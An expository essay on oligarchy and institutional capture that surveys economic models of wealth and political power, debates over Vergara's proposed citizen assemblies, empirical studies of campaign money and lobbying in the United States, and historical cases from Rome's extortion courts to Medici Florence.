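The political scientist Jeffrey Winters, in *Oligarchy* (2011), defines an oligarch as someone with a fortune large enough to pay for its own defence. Oligarchs need not hold office, and they may disagree about religion or foreign policy, but nearly all of them want to keep their wealth. Medieval lords defended theirs with castles and armed men. In a modern state the police and courts protect property, so the rich concentrate on protecting their income from taxes and hire lawyers, accountants and lobbyists to do it. On this account, an oligarchy can exist in a country with honest elections, as long as the voters' decisions leave large fortunes mostly alone.

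The economist Luigi Zingales (2017) describes a Medici vicious circle, named after the Florentine bankers, in which a firm uses money to gain political power and then uses that power to make more money. According to ProMarket's summary of his paper, firms in highly competitive markets have little chance of starting one. Each is so small that lobbying tends to cost more than its share of the benefit, and none earns unusual profits to spend on it. Firms in concentrated markets have both the motive and the money to lobby.

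Even in a concentrated market, the cycle in which wealth buys political power and power brings more wealth may shrink. Suppose a firm spends $1 million on lobbying, earns an extra $5 million from it, and puts a tenth of that into more lobbying. Its second lobbying budget is $500,000, half the first. If each dollar had brought in $20, the second budget would be $2 million. The cycle grows only if the return on each dollar, multiplied by the share that goes back into politics, is greater than one. Evidence that lobbying is profitable therefore isn't enough to show that political power will keep growing.

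### When a litigant can punish the judge

Glaeser, Scheinkman and Shleifer (2002), in *The Injustice of Inequality*, model how unequal power affects a court. Each person in the model decides whether to invest in a project that costs θ for every dollar it returns. She then meets a random stranger, who may seize or destroy the project. If he does, she can sue him for its value.

Both sides offer the judge a secret bribe. Let P be the victim's power to punish a judge who takes her bribe and rules against her, for example by exposing him, and let Q be the offender's power to do the same. The judge also places some value, V, on ruling correctly. The victim wins if

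P + V > Q.

The size of the bribes doesn't appear in this condition, because a bribe matters only by giving the payer a hold over the judge. If V is 3 and the victim's power is 2, an offender with power 4 loses, but one with power 6 wins. In this model, a corruptible court does damage only when the parties are unequal, because two equally powerful litigants get the correct verdict even from a judge who takes bribes.

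In a simpler version, everyone knows V in advance, and nobody goes to court because weak victims know they would lose and offenders leave alone anyone who could beat them. A court may therefore have few cases either because people respect one another's property or because victims have given up.

The risk of losing a project also affects who invests. In the simpler version of the model, a person invests only if the share of people too weak to rob her and get away with it is larger than θ, the project's cost per dollar of return. If that cost is 80 cents, more than 80 percent of the people she might meet must be too weak. People with less power than this don't invest, so they stay poor. Weak courts can thus cause inequality as well as result from it, and more honest judges make investment safe for more people.

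In the model, greater inequality of power leads to more seizures, provided the projects are valuable enough. Its effect on investment depends on a project's cost relative to its return. If the project costs more than half of what it returns, greater inequality discourages people near the threshold from investing. If it costs less than half, people near the threshold are betting on meeting someone very weak, and greater inequality improves their odds.

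These results depend on the assumptions that the judge fears individual litigants, that people hold their power from the start and can't buy it, and that damages are no larger than the loss. The model also limits each person to one project. Glaeser and colleagues relax that limit and find that powerful people may take up the projects that others abandon, so total investment need not fall. They think this does little harm when a country is copying established industrial technology on a large scale, but more when growth depends on local knowledge and small firms. A country might therefore grow well for years even if its courts protect only the powerful.

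One example is Russia, where privatisation between 1992 and 1994 created nearly 40 million shareholders in more than 14,000 companies. Ownership of the valuable companies soon passed to a few groups. These groups used their influence over parliament and the courts to dilute small shareholders' stakes, bought newspapers and television stations, and blocked legal reforms. The winners from privatisation stopped further reform, whereas many economists had expected the losers to do so.

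Glaeser and colleagues also compare growth across 87 observations. Where the rule of law was weak, a 10-point rise in the Gini index, a measure of income inequality, was associated with about 0.9 percentage points less growth in income per head. Where the rule of law was strong, they found no effect. They call this evidence only suggestive, since slow growth or bad institutions could also cause inequality. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* quotes a later paper in which Glaeser, Giacomo Ponzetto and Shleifer report that poorer and less educated people in many countries feel least secure in their property rights. This finding is closer to the mechanism in the model, though people's fears may not match what courts do.

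Glaeser and colleagues want to repair institutions instead of redistributing wealth, because they think many revolutions simply replaced one elite with another. Their formula doesn't settle which approach is better, since a reformer could either raise V by finding judges who care more about the law or reduce the gap between P and Q.

### Why more votes may change nothing

Suppose reformers try to reduce that gap by giving ordinary people more formal power. The model of elites and democracy by Acemoglu and Robinson shows how an elite can cancel the effect. A small group of landowners competes with a much larger number of workers, and whoever wins sets the rules for wages and chooses the next political regime. For the reasons Olson gave, only the landowners find it worth paying for influence. They win if

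φS ≥ ω + η.

Here S is the landowners' total spending, and φ is how much informal power each dollar gives them. The workers' success in organising, ω, varies unpredictably from one period to the next. Democracy gives the workers additional formal power, η, which is zero under a dictatorship.

Each landowner keeps spending until the improvement in his chance of winning from another dollar is worth only a dollar. Winning is worth the same to him under either regime, and a dollar buys the same influence. The landowners therefore aim for the same advantage in both, φS − η, which is the power their spending buys minus the power democracy gives the workers. If $1,000 buys one unit of power and democracy gives the workers 50 units, the landowners together spend $50,000 more than under the dictatorship and have the same chance of winning.

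The offset is perfect only under special conditions. The landowners' money must be as effective in a democracy as in a dictatorship, each extra dollar must cost them no more than the last, and democracy must add a fixed amount to the workers' power. Winning must also be valuable enough that the landowners spend money under both regimes. If money is less effective in a democracy, they recover only part of what they lost.

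Under the same conditions, a somewhat larger η makes the landowning elite more likely to win. It would make a future democracy stronger and more expensive for them to control, so they spend more now to avoid one. If η is large enough, they may give up, and democracy becomes permanent. But even then, elite control may persist if everyone expects it to.

In another version of the model, changing the constitution takes more power than changing the rules on wages. Elections can then survive for a long time while the economic rules favour the elite, which Acemoglu and Robinson call captured democracy. Workers still prefer it to dictatorship if it gives them enough public services. Rules that favour the elite may even be more common in a democracy than under a dictatorship, but this result requires the added assumption that stronger surges of organisation among workers are always less likely than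 weaker ones.

Acemoglu and Robinson compare the American South after the Civil War with England after 1688. Former slaves in the South gained the vote, but landowners intimidated them, took the vote away, limited their movement and kept their wages low. More effective reform took almost another century. England's revolution reduced the Crown's formal power and also abolished trading monopolies and other privileges, so there was less to gain from controlling the government. Both cases fit the model, but Acemoglu and Robinson chose them as illustrations, and the two societies differed in many other ways.

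The model is about whole regimes, but the same logic could apply to a regulator. A new power to revoke licences would be like a rise in η. Firms might respond by spending more on lawyers and lobbying, unless the reform also made that spending less effective or reduced what they gained by winning.

### Tribunes and local assemblies

Some political theorists conclude that ordinary people need institutions that the rich cannot easily enter. Wealth helps candidates get the supporters, publicity and organisation they need, so elections tend to favour the rich even when everyone has one vote. In *Machiavellian Democracy* (2011), John McCormick proposes reviving the Roman tribunes as a body of 51 citizens, chosen by lottery for a single year from households outside the wealthiest tenth. During their term, they could veto one act of Congress, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision.

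The political theorist Camila Vergara thinks McCormick's tribunes would have too little power. In her book *Systemic Corruption* (2020), she proposes a network of local assemblies that could veto laws, propose new ones and start revising the constitution. A decision would become binding once a majority of the assemblies in a city, province or country approved it. A tribunate chosen by lot would enforce these decisions and fight corruption among officials. Guerrero (2021), in *Systemic corruption*, reports that members would need a year's residence and could not hold political, judicial, cultural or religious authority, or lobby for corporations or wealthy individuals.

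Vergara bases her proposed assemblies on ideas from Machiavelli and from the Marquis de Condorcet, who designed a system of local assemblies during the French Revolution. Elected representatives would still do most of the governing, and the assemblies would judge the results. She answers republicans who rely on courts and elections that it is wishful thinking to expect scattered citizens to defend themselves without an organisation.

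Her idea of corruption is just as broad. She finds it in any rules or institutions with "the effect of benefiting the wealthy at the expense of the majority", as Bagg explains in *Review of Systemic Corruption*. Intentions don't matter, and officials can contribute by failing to prevent such results. Carpenter and Moss, by contrast, require proof that an industry intended to capture its regulator.

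In a more recent essay, *The Struggles against Oligarchy*, Vergara cites the distribution of wealth as evidence. The richest tenth of people own almost 62 percent of wealth in Europe and almost 70 percent in Latin America, while the poorer half own less than 3 percent in both. She adds that the richest tenth own more than half of the wealth in every country, from Norway (52.7 percent) to China (67.9 percent). But the figure for China makes it harder to blame representative constitutions for this inequality, because China doesn't choose its rulers through competitive elections. The differences between countries might also depend more on parties, taxes and history than on whether ordinary people have assemblies of their own.

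### Would the rich capture the assemblies too?

Bagg accepts much of Vergara's diagnosis but sees little reason to think that local assemblies would resist the wealthy better than parliaments do. Vergara acknowledges that even Rome's tribunate eventually came under oligarchic control. Bagg argues that whether assemblies would help depends on how the rich get their way. If they do it by holding office, an institution that excludes office-holders should help. If they do it by pressuring a few key officials, they might find millions of people harder to influence. But a smaller number of people would still set the agenda, and they might be less experienced than career officials and answer to no organised group.

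The assemblies would help least if wealth works by influencing what people know and whether they take part. Advertising and disinformation can reach people at a meeting as easily as at a polling station. Bagg cites research suggesting that referendums often make it easier for wealthy interests to win. Tsai argues in *The Future of Materialist Constitutionalism* that excluding the rich from an assembly would not stop them from funding politicians and campaigns outside it. He is more hopeful than Bagg about referendums, and mentions Florida's 2018 vote to restore voting rights to 1.4 million people with criminal convictions.

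Vergara's essay argues that recent reforms in Latin America disappointed people because they left the final decision with representatives. In Ecuador, for example, 21 proposals from citizens gathered enough signatures between 2008 and 2018 for Congress to consider them, but none became law. This shows that a right to make proposals can achieve very little, but it doesn't show that wealth would have less influence over assemblies whose decisions were binding.

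Vergara's other reply is the example of Chile, where thousands of neighbourhood assemblies formed during the 2019 uprising. Their members discussed a new constitution, and tenant associations drafted an article on housing. This is good evidence that ordinary people can write constitutional law. But Chile's voters rejected the finished text in 2022, which she blames on media sabotage, disinformation and a lack of information. If she is right, the episode supports Bagg's worry, since a campaign that can sway a national referendum might also sway the assemblies.

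### Are the few and the many real groups?

Vergara follows Machiavelli in treating the division between the few and the many as permanent. Bagg objects that she defines the few as the rich when she writes about oligarchic outcomes, but mainly as people in authority when she decides who may join an assembly. By the second definition, a very rich woman who holds no office could count as one of the many, and representative bodies would be oligarchic whatever they did for the poor.

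Bagg also doubts that most people think of themselves as plebeians. Many consider themselves middle class, or care more about their religion, race, region or job. He thinks that if they did unite around shared economic interests, they could elect their own party and would not need separate assemblies. He expects unions and mass parties, which bring people together over years, to create that unity better than voluntary meetings three times a year. Bolivia partly supports his view. Evo Morales won power through elections, and by Vergara's figures poverty fell from 42.7 to 16.5 percent between 2007 and 2023. But the richest tenth's share of wealth fell by only five percentage points, so her complaint about what elections can achieve is still partly justified.

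Majorities can also oppress. Tsai points out that white majorities in the United States used state and local institutions to dominate minorities, and that hostility to immigrants has been widely popular. He thinks a constitution may need to protect minorities from the majority as well as the majority from the rich. Flohr (2025), in *Mikkel Flohr reviews Systemic Corruption*, raises nearly the opposite objection. He asks why a republic should accept the rule of elites, even if they will always tend to emerge, rather than keep trying to end it.

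"Systemic corruption" may also just be a new name for inequality, much as Hasen suspects of Lessig's dependence corruption. If any rule that favours the rich over the majority is corrupt, then corruption can't also explain why such rules exist. Tsai asks Vergara to say more about how individual conduct, political culture and institutions cause one another. Vergara's essay partly does this by describing corruption as a process in which powerful people's self-serving behaviour becomes normal and then legal, through laws on property, tax, companies and campaign money. Historians could check this causal claim by finding out who wrote those laws and why, though it is harder to establish than a gap in wealth.

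### What would count against the view

A believer in oligarchy can explain almost any policy after the fact, reading a tax cut for the rich as a sign of their power and a new health service as a concession to keep everyone else quiet. A version of this view is worth testing only if it rules out some possible outcome.

Winters's version would lose support if the very rich regularly spent large sums on both sides of disputes over taxing fortunes. Acemoglu and Robinson's model implies that an elite that loses formal power will put more into lobbying, bribery or force, unless the reform also reduces what the elite can gain or makes influence harder to gain. It would count against the model if giving the poor the vote changed a country's wages and taxes for decades, even though neither condition held and the elite made no extra effort. Researchers would need to judge those conditions before looking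 at the outcome, because otherwise they could claim that any successful reform had been large enough to meet one of them. The court model would lose support if weak people sued strong ones as readily as they sued their equals, and won as often when their cases were equally good.

Vergara's claim about elections would be weaker if unions and parties explained most of the difference between countries that treat the poor well and those that don't. Her remedy needs a separate test, such as comparing cities that have binding assemblies with similar cities that don't.

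The broadest test is to find issues on which the rich and most voters disagree and count how often each side gets its way. If the rich won no more often than other people, it would be hard to call the country an oligarchy. But this count leaves out proposals that nobody dares to make, as in Lessig's Lesterland.

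## The sceptical view, and what studies of money find

Researchers who have counted how often affluent Americans get their way disagree about the result. Long before those studies, many political scientists doubted that money buys policy. According to *How Campaign Money Facilitates Access to Policymakers* (2015), the American Journal of Political Science's online summary of one of its articles, most political scientists find it obvious that donations don't influence policymakers, though many people find the opposite obvious.

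### Tullock's puzzle

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics. Campaign spending was about $200 million, while hundreds of billions of dollars in public spending and regulatory costs were supposedly at stake. If contributions bought policy, people should have been willing to pay far more. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) found much the same gap three decades later. Candidates, parties and political groups raised about $3 billion for the 2000 elections, and the federal government spent $2 trillion that year. Defence contractors and people associated with them gave $13.2 million, while the government's defence contracts were worth about $134 billion.

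The sugar industry seems to have got an even higher return on its contributions. The economist Thomas Stratmann estimated that a $3,000 contribution made a legislator almost certain to vote for the industry in 1985. The industry won that vote 267 to 146, and he estimated that it would have lost 203 to 210 without its contributions. The 64 extra votes cost about $192,000 and protected a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years, or roughly $26,000 for each dollar contributed.

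Ansolabehere and colleagues doubt that a market can work like this. If votes were so cheap, other industries would buy them too, and the soft-drink companies that paid the higher sugar prices could have outbid the sugar producers. Yet 40 percent of the Fortune 500 companies had no political action committee (PAC), the legal vehicle through which companies and unions give to candidates. Legal limits did not hold donors back either, since a PAC could give a candidate $10,000 over two years but the average gift was $1,700.

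Their own explanation is that most people give to campaigns for the same reasons they give to public radio, because they care about the cause or a friend asked them. About 21 million Americans contributed in 2000, and the average gift was $115, which is too little to buy a tax break. Even the 94 top executives they studied gave about 0.05 percent of their pay, close to the 0.04 percent of national income that went to campaigns overall. An earlier version of the paper, *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?*, adds that contributions had not risen appreciably as a share of the economy in over a century, although government had grown enormously.

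This explanation fits individuals better than organised groups. Business PACs give more to committee chairs and adjust their gifts to a candidate's chance of winning, as an investor would. Ansolabehere and colleagues accept this but point out that PACs supply only a small part of campaign money, so politicians can manage without any one of them.

The puzzle has other possible explanations. The sugar producers won by 121 votes, so another $192,000 might have bought them nothing, however profitable the first $192,000 was. Campaign contributions are also only part of what companies spend on politics. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, estimate that 6.3 percent of large American companies' charitable giving may be politically motivated. That amount is 2.5 times their annual PAC contributions and 35 percent of their federal lobbying spending, which implies that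 they spend about seven times as much on lobbying as on PAC contributions. The legal limits also matter less now, because independent groups have been able to spend as much as they like on elections since *Citizens United*.

But even ten times as much spending would be tiny beside a $2 trillion budget. Tullock's puzzle is therefore a good reason to doubt that most policy favours whoever spends the most, though it is a weaker reason to doubt that a firm can cheaply influence a decision that hardly anyone else is watching.

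### Do contributions change votes?

Researchers have tested the influence of money more directly by checking whether legislators who receive larger contributions vote differently. Ansolabehere and colleagues surveyed nearly 40 such studies. In about three out of four tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's position.

One success in four is still far more than the one in about 40 that chance alone would produce in the expected direction at the usual standard of significance. But an oil company tends to give to legislators who already favour drilling, so its contributions would match their votes even if the money changed nobody's mind.

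To deal with this problem, Ansolabehere and colleagues used the scores that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gave House members between 1978 and 1994 for voting its way. The scores run from 0 to 100. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a change of at most 2 points, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican was associated with a change of more than 30. When they compared the same legislator's scores across years with more or less money, the effect of contributions disappeared. They found similar patterns in the scores of five other organisations.

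This is strong evidence about well-known votes. The Chamber picked 12 to 20 bills for each Congress, and on such bills a legislator's party and voters usually have firm views. Money might matter more on a technical amendment that no newspaper covers. Comparing a legislator's votes over time also can't detect the influence of a donor who gives the same amount and gets the same vote every year.

Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, point out that donors' strategies can hide influence as well as exaggerate it. Suppose an industry gives mostly to legislators inclined to vote against it, and wins half of them over. Those legislators will still vote with the industry less often than the supporters it didn't need to pay. A legislator may also help a rich person hoping for a first donation, or to stop him funding an opponent. Kalla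 and Broockman compare studies that look only at money spent to a police force that thinks guns hardly help robbers because few robbers fire them.

### Rival lobbies, useful knowledge and extortion

Sceptics also point out that companies spend much of their lobbying money fighting one another. Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists followed 98 issues in Washington for their book *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). Policy didn't change on most of them, and the side with more resources did not reliably win. But Baumgartner and his colleagues argue that existing policy already reflects earlier victories by the well-off, who often need only to prevent change. Rivalry between companies is also least likely to help when the people harmed are scattered and, for the reasons Olson gave, have no lobby.

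Lobbyists can also improve a rule by telling officials things they don't know. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from when American regulators drafted the Volcker Rule, which restricts speculative trading by banks. Wells Fargo complained that the draft seemed to require a separate check on every transaction, and the regulators reworded one exemption to make clear that it did not. A bank that trades every day is well placed to spot such a problem, and an agency that refused to listen to banks would write worse rules.

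In *Money for Nothing* (1997), the law professor and economist Fred McChesney argued that politicians can threaten an industry with a costly law and then accept contributions for dropping it. The industry then pays to keep what it already has, rather than to gain a favour as in the usual story of bribery. One of his examples is a rule for used-car dealers. Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission to start work on the rule in 1975 and vetoed the result in 1982, after dealers had given money to many members of Congress.

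Extortion could explain why contributions rarely seem to change policy, since the payer wants policy to stay as it is. It also puts the politician in control, as Walpole's critics feared. But Tullock's puzzle is a problem for McChesney's account too, because legislators who could credibly threaten a $134 billion industry should be able to extract more than $13.2 million.

To the public, extortion may look much like capture. If the used-car rule was worth having, buyers lost it whether the dealers or the legislators acted first. The difference matters more when choosing a remedy, because giving officials new powers over an industry would help if the problem is weak officials, but would give extortionists more to threaten with.

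### Access, agenda and decision

Most of this argument has been about votes, but an official can help a donor long before anyone votes. Money might buy access, meaning a hearing from someone with power. It might influence the agenda, meaning which problems, proposals and arguments officials take seriously. Or it might change a decision, such as a vote, the text of a rule or an order to close a bank. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, an article on foreign lobbying, explains that access is worth little in itself but gives a group a chance to influence how legislators draft a bill and revise it in committee.

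Keating's case shows why it helps to distinguish between these. Congress never voted on the senators' meeting with the regulators or on the delay in closing Lincoln, so a study of voting records would have found nothing unusual.

### Who gets a meeting

Kalla and Broockman measured access with an experiment in the summer of 2013. CREDO Action, a liberal organisation, emailed the offices of 191 members of the House to ask for meetings in support of a bill to ban a chemical. Everyone who would attend was both a constituent and a political donor. The email described these people as "local campaign donors" to 64 offices, which the researchers picked at random, and as "local constituents" to the other 127. The rest of the request was essentially the same, so any consistent difference in the replies should come from that description.

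Offices that knew they were dealing with donors agreed to a meeting slightly more often, 48 percent against 43 percent, but that difference could easily be chance. The gap was larger for meetings with senior people. Donors met the member of Congress or the chief of staff, the most senior aide, in 12.5 percent of cases, compared with 2.4 percent for constituents. If the donor label had made no difference, a gap that large would appear in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments.

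The percentages are based on only eight offices out of 64 and three out of 127, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger than fivefold. The experiment also involved only one organisation, one bill and one party. Some offices may have taken the word "donors" as a sign that the group cared strongly about the bill. On the other hand, the email never said that these people had given to the legislator, and a donor who has handed over large cheques in person might expect a warmer welcome.

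Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, sent freedom-of-information requests to local governments in five American states and found no evidence that donors had better access. Officials generally have a legal duty to answer an information request from anybody, whereas a member of Congress can choose whom to meet, so this finding contradicts Kalla and Broockman's less directly than it first seems to. The contrast suggests that rules requiring equal treatment may prevent donors from getting better access, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to prove it.

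A company can also hire someone who already has access. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, studied how the income of lobbyists who had once worked for a senator changed when that senator left office. A sudden fall would suggest that clients had been paying for the connection rather than the expertise that lobbyists often say they are paid for, because an expert on drug patents knows just as much about them after her old boss retires.

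Revenue fell by 24 percent, or about $182,000 a year for a typical former aide. It had not been declining before the senator left, but it dropped within six months and was still about 20 percent lower three years later. The senator's power also seemed to matter. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found a drop of 36 percent when the senator had sat on the Finance Committee and 31 percent for Appropriations, but no significant effect when he had sat on neither. They also found no significant effect across the House as a whole, where a single member has less power.

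This is the best evidence that connections have a market price, though it comes from only 88 lobbyists whose senator left office. It measures what clients pay rather than what they get, and clients might overestimate what a former aide can do for them, or hire her to fend off the kind of threat McChesney described. But firms that wasted money on connections for years would presumably notice eventually, so the payments probably bought at least a hearing.

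### Who sets the agenda

In 1990 Richard Hall and Frank Wayman studied three bills in House committees and found that contributions predicted how hard members worked on a bill better than they predicted votes. Groups mostly gave to members who already agreed with them, and those members then spent more time drafting, negotiating and offering amendments. Because the study was not an experiment, it can't rule out that dairy money, for example, went to legislators who were already planning to work on milk prices. If the contributions did cause the extra work, a donor can benefit from giving to a legislator without changing the legislator's opinion.

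The wording of regulations is another part of the agenda. Bertrand and colleagues (2021) collected 981,232 comments that organisations sent to American agencies about proposed rules between 2003 and 2016, and matched them with grants from large companies' charitable foundations. An agency may give extra weight to a charity that agrees with a company because it expects the two to have different interests, and it may not know that the company has funded the charity.

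Bertrand and colleagues found that a charity was 76 percent more likely to comment on the same rule as a company in the year after the company donated to it. They compared each pair with itself in other years, so the result doesn't simply reflect a lasting shared interest. The charity's comment was also closer in wording to the company's than other charities' comments were, and the two did not seem to be using similar words to argue opposite sides. Donations made after the comment showed no such pattern, which makes it less likely that a general rise in shared interests explains the result.

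Bertrand and colleagues give two possible reasons. Some charities may change their position for money. An association of children's dentists had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but after the Coca-Cola Foundation gave it $1 million, it described the scientific evidence as "unclear". Or a company may look for charities that already agree with it and pay for the staff they need to say so. The agency would be misled either way, because it would see apparently independent support without knowing who had paid for it. A Monsanto executive discussing the defence of the company's weedkiller wrote that "the key will be keeping Monsanto in the background".

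When an agency publishes a final rule, it also publishes a discussion of the comments it received. That discussion was more similar to a company's comment when a charity the company had recently funded also commented, though the difference was modest, at 16 percent of a standard deviation. Agencies that usually name commenters mentioned these companies 33 percent more often, but the effect was much weaker across all agencies.

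Wells Fargo's complaint that the Volcker Rule was too complex fits the pattern. The Black Economic Council, which had recently received a grant from the bank, told the regulators the same thing. An official would have been wrong to count these as two independent opinions, though both may have been right and the change may have improved the rule.

The results do not show whether the comments changed the rules themselves, because Bertrand and colleagues did not compare the comments with the rules' binding text. Its legal language is too different from that of the comments, and changing one word can matter a great deal. They also could not observe phone calls and private meetings, although the results did not change when they accounted for the companies' lobbying spending.

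A study by Geoffrey Lorenz helps explain why a company might want a charity on its side. Lorenz looked at bills in Congress between 2005 and 2014 and found that committees were more likely to consider those with support from a diverse coalition of groups. The size of the coalition and its members' PAC contributions made no difference. A sceptic can take this as good news, since legislators respond to broad support and not to cash. But if companies can use grants to make their support look broader than it is, money may be influencing the agenda in a way that counts of campaign contributions don't measure.

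### Whose preferences become policy

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. They estimated support for each change among people on middle incomes and among those at the 90th percentile, where a household earns more than nine-tenths of others. They also recorded which major interest groups were for or against each change, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

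The views of middle-income people predicted policy reasonably well on their own. But when Gilens and Page also accounted for the preferences of affluent people and interest groups, the influence of middle-income people fell almost to zero, while the influence of the other two stayed large. The government adopted about 18 percent of the changes that one in five affluent people supported, and about 45 percent of those that four in five supported. Many journalists took this as proof that the United States was an oligarchy.

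Critics soon disputed that reading. Omar Bashir pointed out in 2015 that the calculation accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes, so it left out most of what decides policy. Middle-income and affluent people also agree so often that their influence is hard to separate statistically. Bashir used simulated data to show that the method could miss real influence by average citizens.

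Peter Enns, also writing in 2015, argued that middle-income people get most of what they want even if officials listen only to the affluent. The two groups tend to rank policies in a similar order and to change their minds in the same direction. Gilens replied that this is only "democracy by coincidence". A tenant whose landlord happens to share her taste in wallpaper gets the wallpaper she likes but has no say over it. Pettit would call that domination, because she depends on the landlord's goodwill. Enns is probably right about most outcomes, but outcomes alone don't show who has power, as Gilens points out.

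Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalysed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017). Majorities of affluent and middle-income people agreed on nearly 90 percent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and middle-income people 47 percent. With so few cases, a gap of that size could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence of oligarchy.

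A simple count of wins gives a small disagreement the same weight as a large one, and a minor bill the same weight as a major tax cut. The data also provide little evidence about the people Winters calls oligarchs. A household at the 90th percentile earned about $146,000 in 2012, far too little to pay for a private team of lobbyists. The data also exclude proposals that pollsters never asked about.

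None of these authors measured contributions, so even a large advantage for the affluent wouldn't show that they had paid for it. It could also arise because legislators are usually well off themselves and richer people vote more. Fewer researchers have compared contributions with an agency's decisions. Ansolabehere and colleagues cite one study, by Wendy Hansen and Kee Ok Park, of American officials who decide whether foreign companies are selling goods at unfairly low prices. An industry's PAC contributions typically had no effect on its chances of winning a case.

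### What remains in dispute

Reasonable people on both sides can accept that donors get better meetings, that connections to powerful senators are valuable, and that contributions rarely change a legislator's vote on a famous bill. They still disagree about whether money and connections influence other decisions, such as which amendment a legislator writes or which objection an agency answers.

Sceptics can fairly ask anyone who claims to know how much policy is for sale to show them a decision that would have gone the other way without the money. Such evidence is very hard to find, because the most worrying influence may leave no vote or poll behind, and much of lobbyists' effort goes into preventing action. The sceptics' opponents can abuse this difficulty by assuming that whenever no effect is found, it must be hidden. The studies of charities and former aides are more useful than such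 speculation because the researchers found payments that few people were tracking and then checked what changed around them.

Even perfect data would not settle the whole disagreement. Thompson asks whether a legislator decides on the merits, follows fair procedures and keeps the public's confidence. On his view, a Congress where donors meet the chief of staff and constituents meet a junior aide has a problem even if neither group gets the vote it wanted. Someone who cares only about which policies a country adopts can reasonably be less troubled.

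The evidence also comes mostly from elected politicians, who need voters and have many possible donors. An inspector or auditor may deal with a single company for years, on questions that no voter follows. The sceptics' reassuring results about Congress may therefore not apply to these officials. Still, they aren't necessarily easier to influence than politicians, since they have no campaigns to fund and may have a legal duty to treat everyone alike.

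Even the clearest experiment does not show whether access affects decisions. During Kalla and Broockman's study, nine legislators signed on to CREDO Action's bill, and the proportion who signed was the same whether or not their offices had heard about the donors. Nine signers were too few for the comparison to detect a moderate effect, and the House never voted on the bill.

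## Do captured institutions recover? Five historical cases

Studies of meetings and votes usually cover a few years, too short a time to show whether an overseer that has lost its independence ever regains it. Historians can follow an institution for a century or more, and they have good records for Rome's extortion court, the governments of Florence and Venice, the East India Company and the regulation of American railways. In each case, powerful people gained influence over a body that was supposed to check them. To recover, that body had to regain the ability to find out what they were doing, judge it on the evidence and enforce its judgement.

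### Rome changes its juries

Rome sent senators abroad to govern its provinces, and a governor could take a great deal from people who had no vote in Rome. In 149 BC the tribune Lucius Calpurnius Piso carried a law creating Rome's first permanent criminal court, to try governors for extortion. The jurors were senators judging their colleagues, and many had governed a province or hoped to. A guilty governor only had to give back what he had taken, and provincials needed a Roman patron to bring their claim.

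In the late 120s BC, Gaius Gracchus gave the juries to the equestrians, who were rich men outside the Senate, so senators no longer judged one another. But companies of equestrians also bought the right to collect taxes in the provinces, and governors were responsible for restraining them. A governor who did this well could later face a jury from the same class as the tax collectors he had angered.

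This seems to have happened to Publius Rutilius Rufus. In about 97 BC, as deputy to the governor of Asia, in what is now western Turkey, he tried to protect the inhabitants from extortion by equestrians. A few years later a prosecutor accused him of extorting money from the same inhabitants, and the jury convicted him. He then went to live in the province, which suggests that the people there did not think he had robbed them. The surviving accounts may flatter him, since they largely follow Cicero, who admired him.

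Cicero also claimed that in nearly fifty years of equestrian juries, nobody had suspected a juror of taking a bribe. Even if that is true, Rutilius could have been innocent, because jurors who wanted to protect their own class's profits did not need a bribe to convict him.

The dictator Sulla gave jury service back to senators around 81 BC. In 70 BC Cicero prosecuted Gaius Verres, who had governed Sicily for three years, before a jury of senators. Verres's friends hoped to prolong the trial into the next year, when one of their allies would preside, so Cicero cut short his opening speech and went straight to the witnesses. He warned the jurors that if they acquitted such an obvious thief, the Senate would lose control of the courts. Verres left for exile before the trial ended.

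The Senate still lost its monopoly on juries that year, when a new law divided the seats equally among senators, equestrians and a third group of well-off citizens, the *tribuni aerarii*. Verres's case shows that senators could drive out one of their own when the public was watching and a rival class wanted their jury seats, but not that they would have done so without that pressure.

Under the new law, no single class had a majority, so a defendant needed support from at least two. This design was better than either of the earlier ones, but jurors from all three classes could still be bribed. In 61 BC a mixed jury acquitted the politician Publius Clodius of sacrilege by 31 votes to 25, and Cicero wrote to a friend that someone had bribed the jurors. Julius Caesar's stricter extortion law of 59 BC outlasted the republic by centuries, but under the empire a governor's fate depended mostly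 on the emperor.

### Florence keeps its offices and loses the draw

The republic of Florence chose its leaders partly by lot. According to Brown University's *Brief Historical Overview*, a special commission first voted on the candidates. Officials then put the approved names in bags, locked the bags in a church, and drew names when posts fell vacant. The nine men who led the government served for two months. A man whose name was drawn could not serve if he owed taxes or had held office too recently. Rivals would soon replace anyone who abused his position, and for several decades no family stayed dominant for long.

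Wars in the 1420s left the republic short of money, and it began to borrow from rich citizens. Belloc, Drago and colleagues (2022), in *Wealth Accumulation and Institutional Capture*, calculate that the banker Cosimo de' Medici and his brother supplied 28 percent of these loans between 1427 and 1434. In 1433 a government friendly to the rival Albizzi family banished Cosimo. A year later the draw produced a government that favoured him. It called an assembly of citizens, which approved an emergency commission, and the commission brought Cosimo home and exiled the head of the Albizzi. New bags of names were then prepared for the draw.

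The Medici left the offices as they were but controlled which names could be drawn to fill them. Nicolai Rubinstein's *The Government of Florence under the Medici* (1966) shows how officials called *accoppiatori* selected candidates before the draw and at times in effect appointed the government. The article *Crise, pouvoirs d'exception et assise d'une domination* (2023) attributes the family's decades of dominance to its control of the candidate lists combined with its use of emergency commissions.

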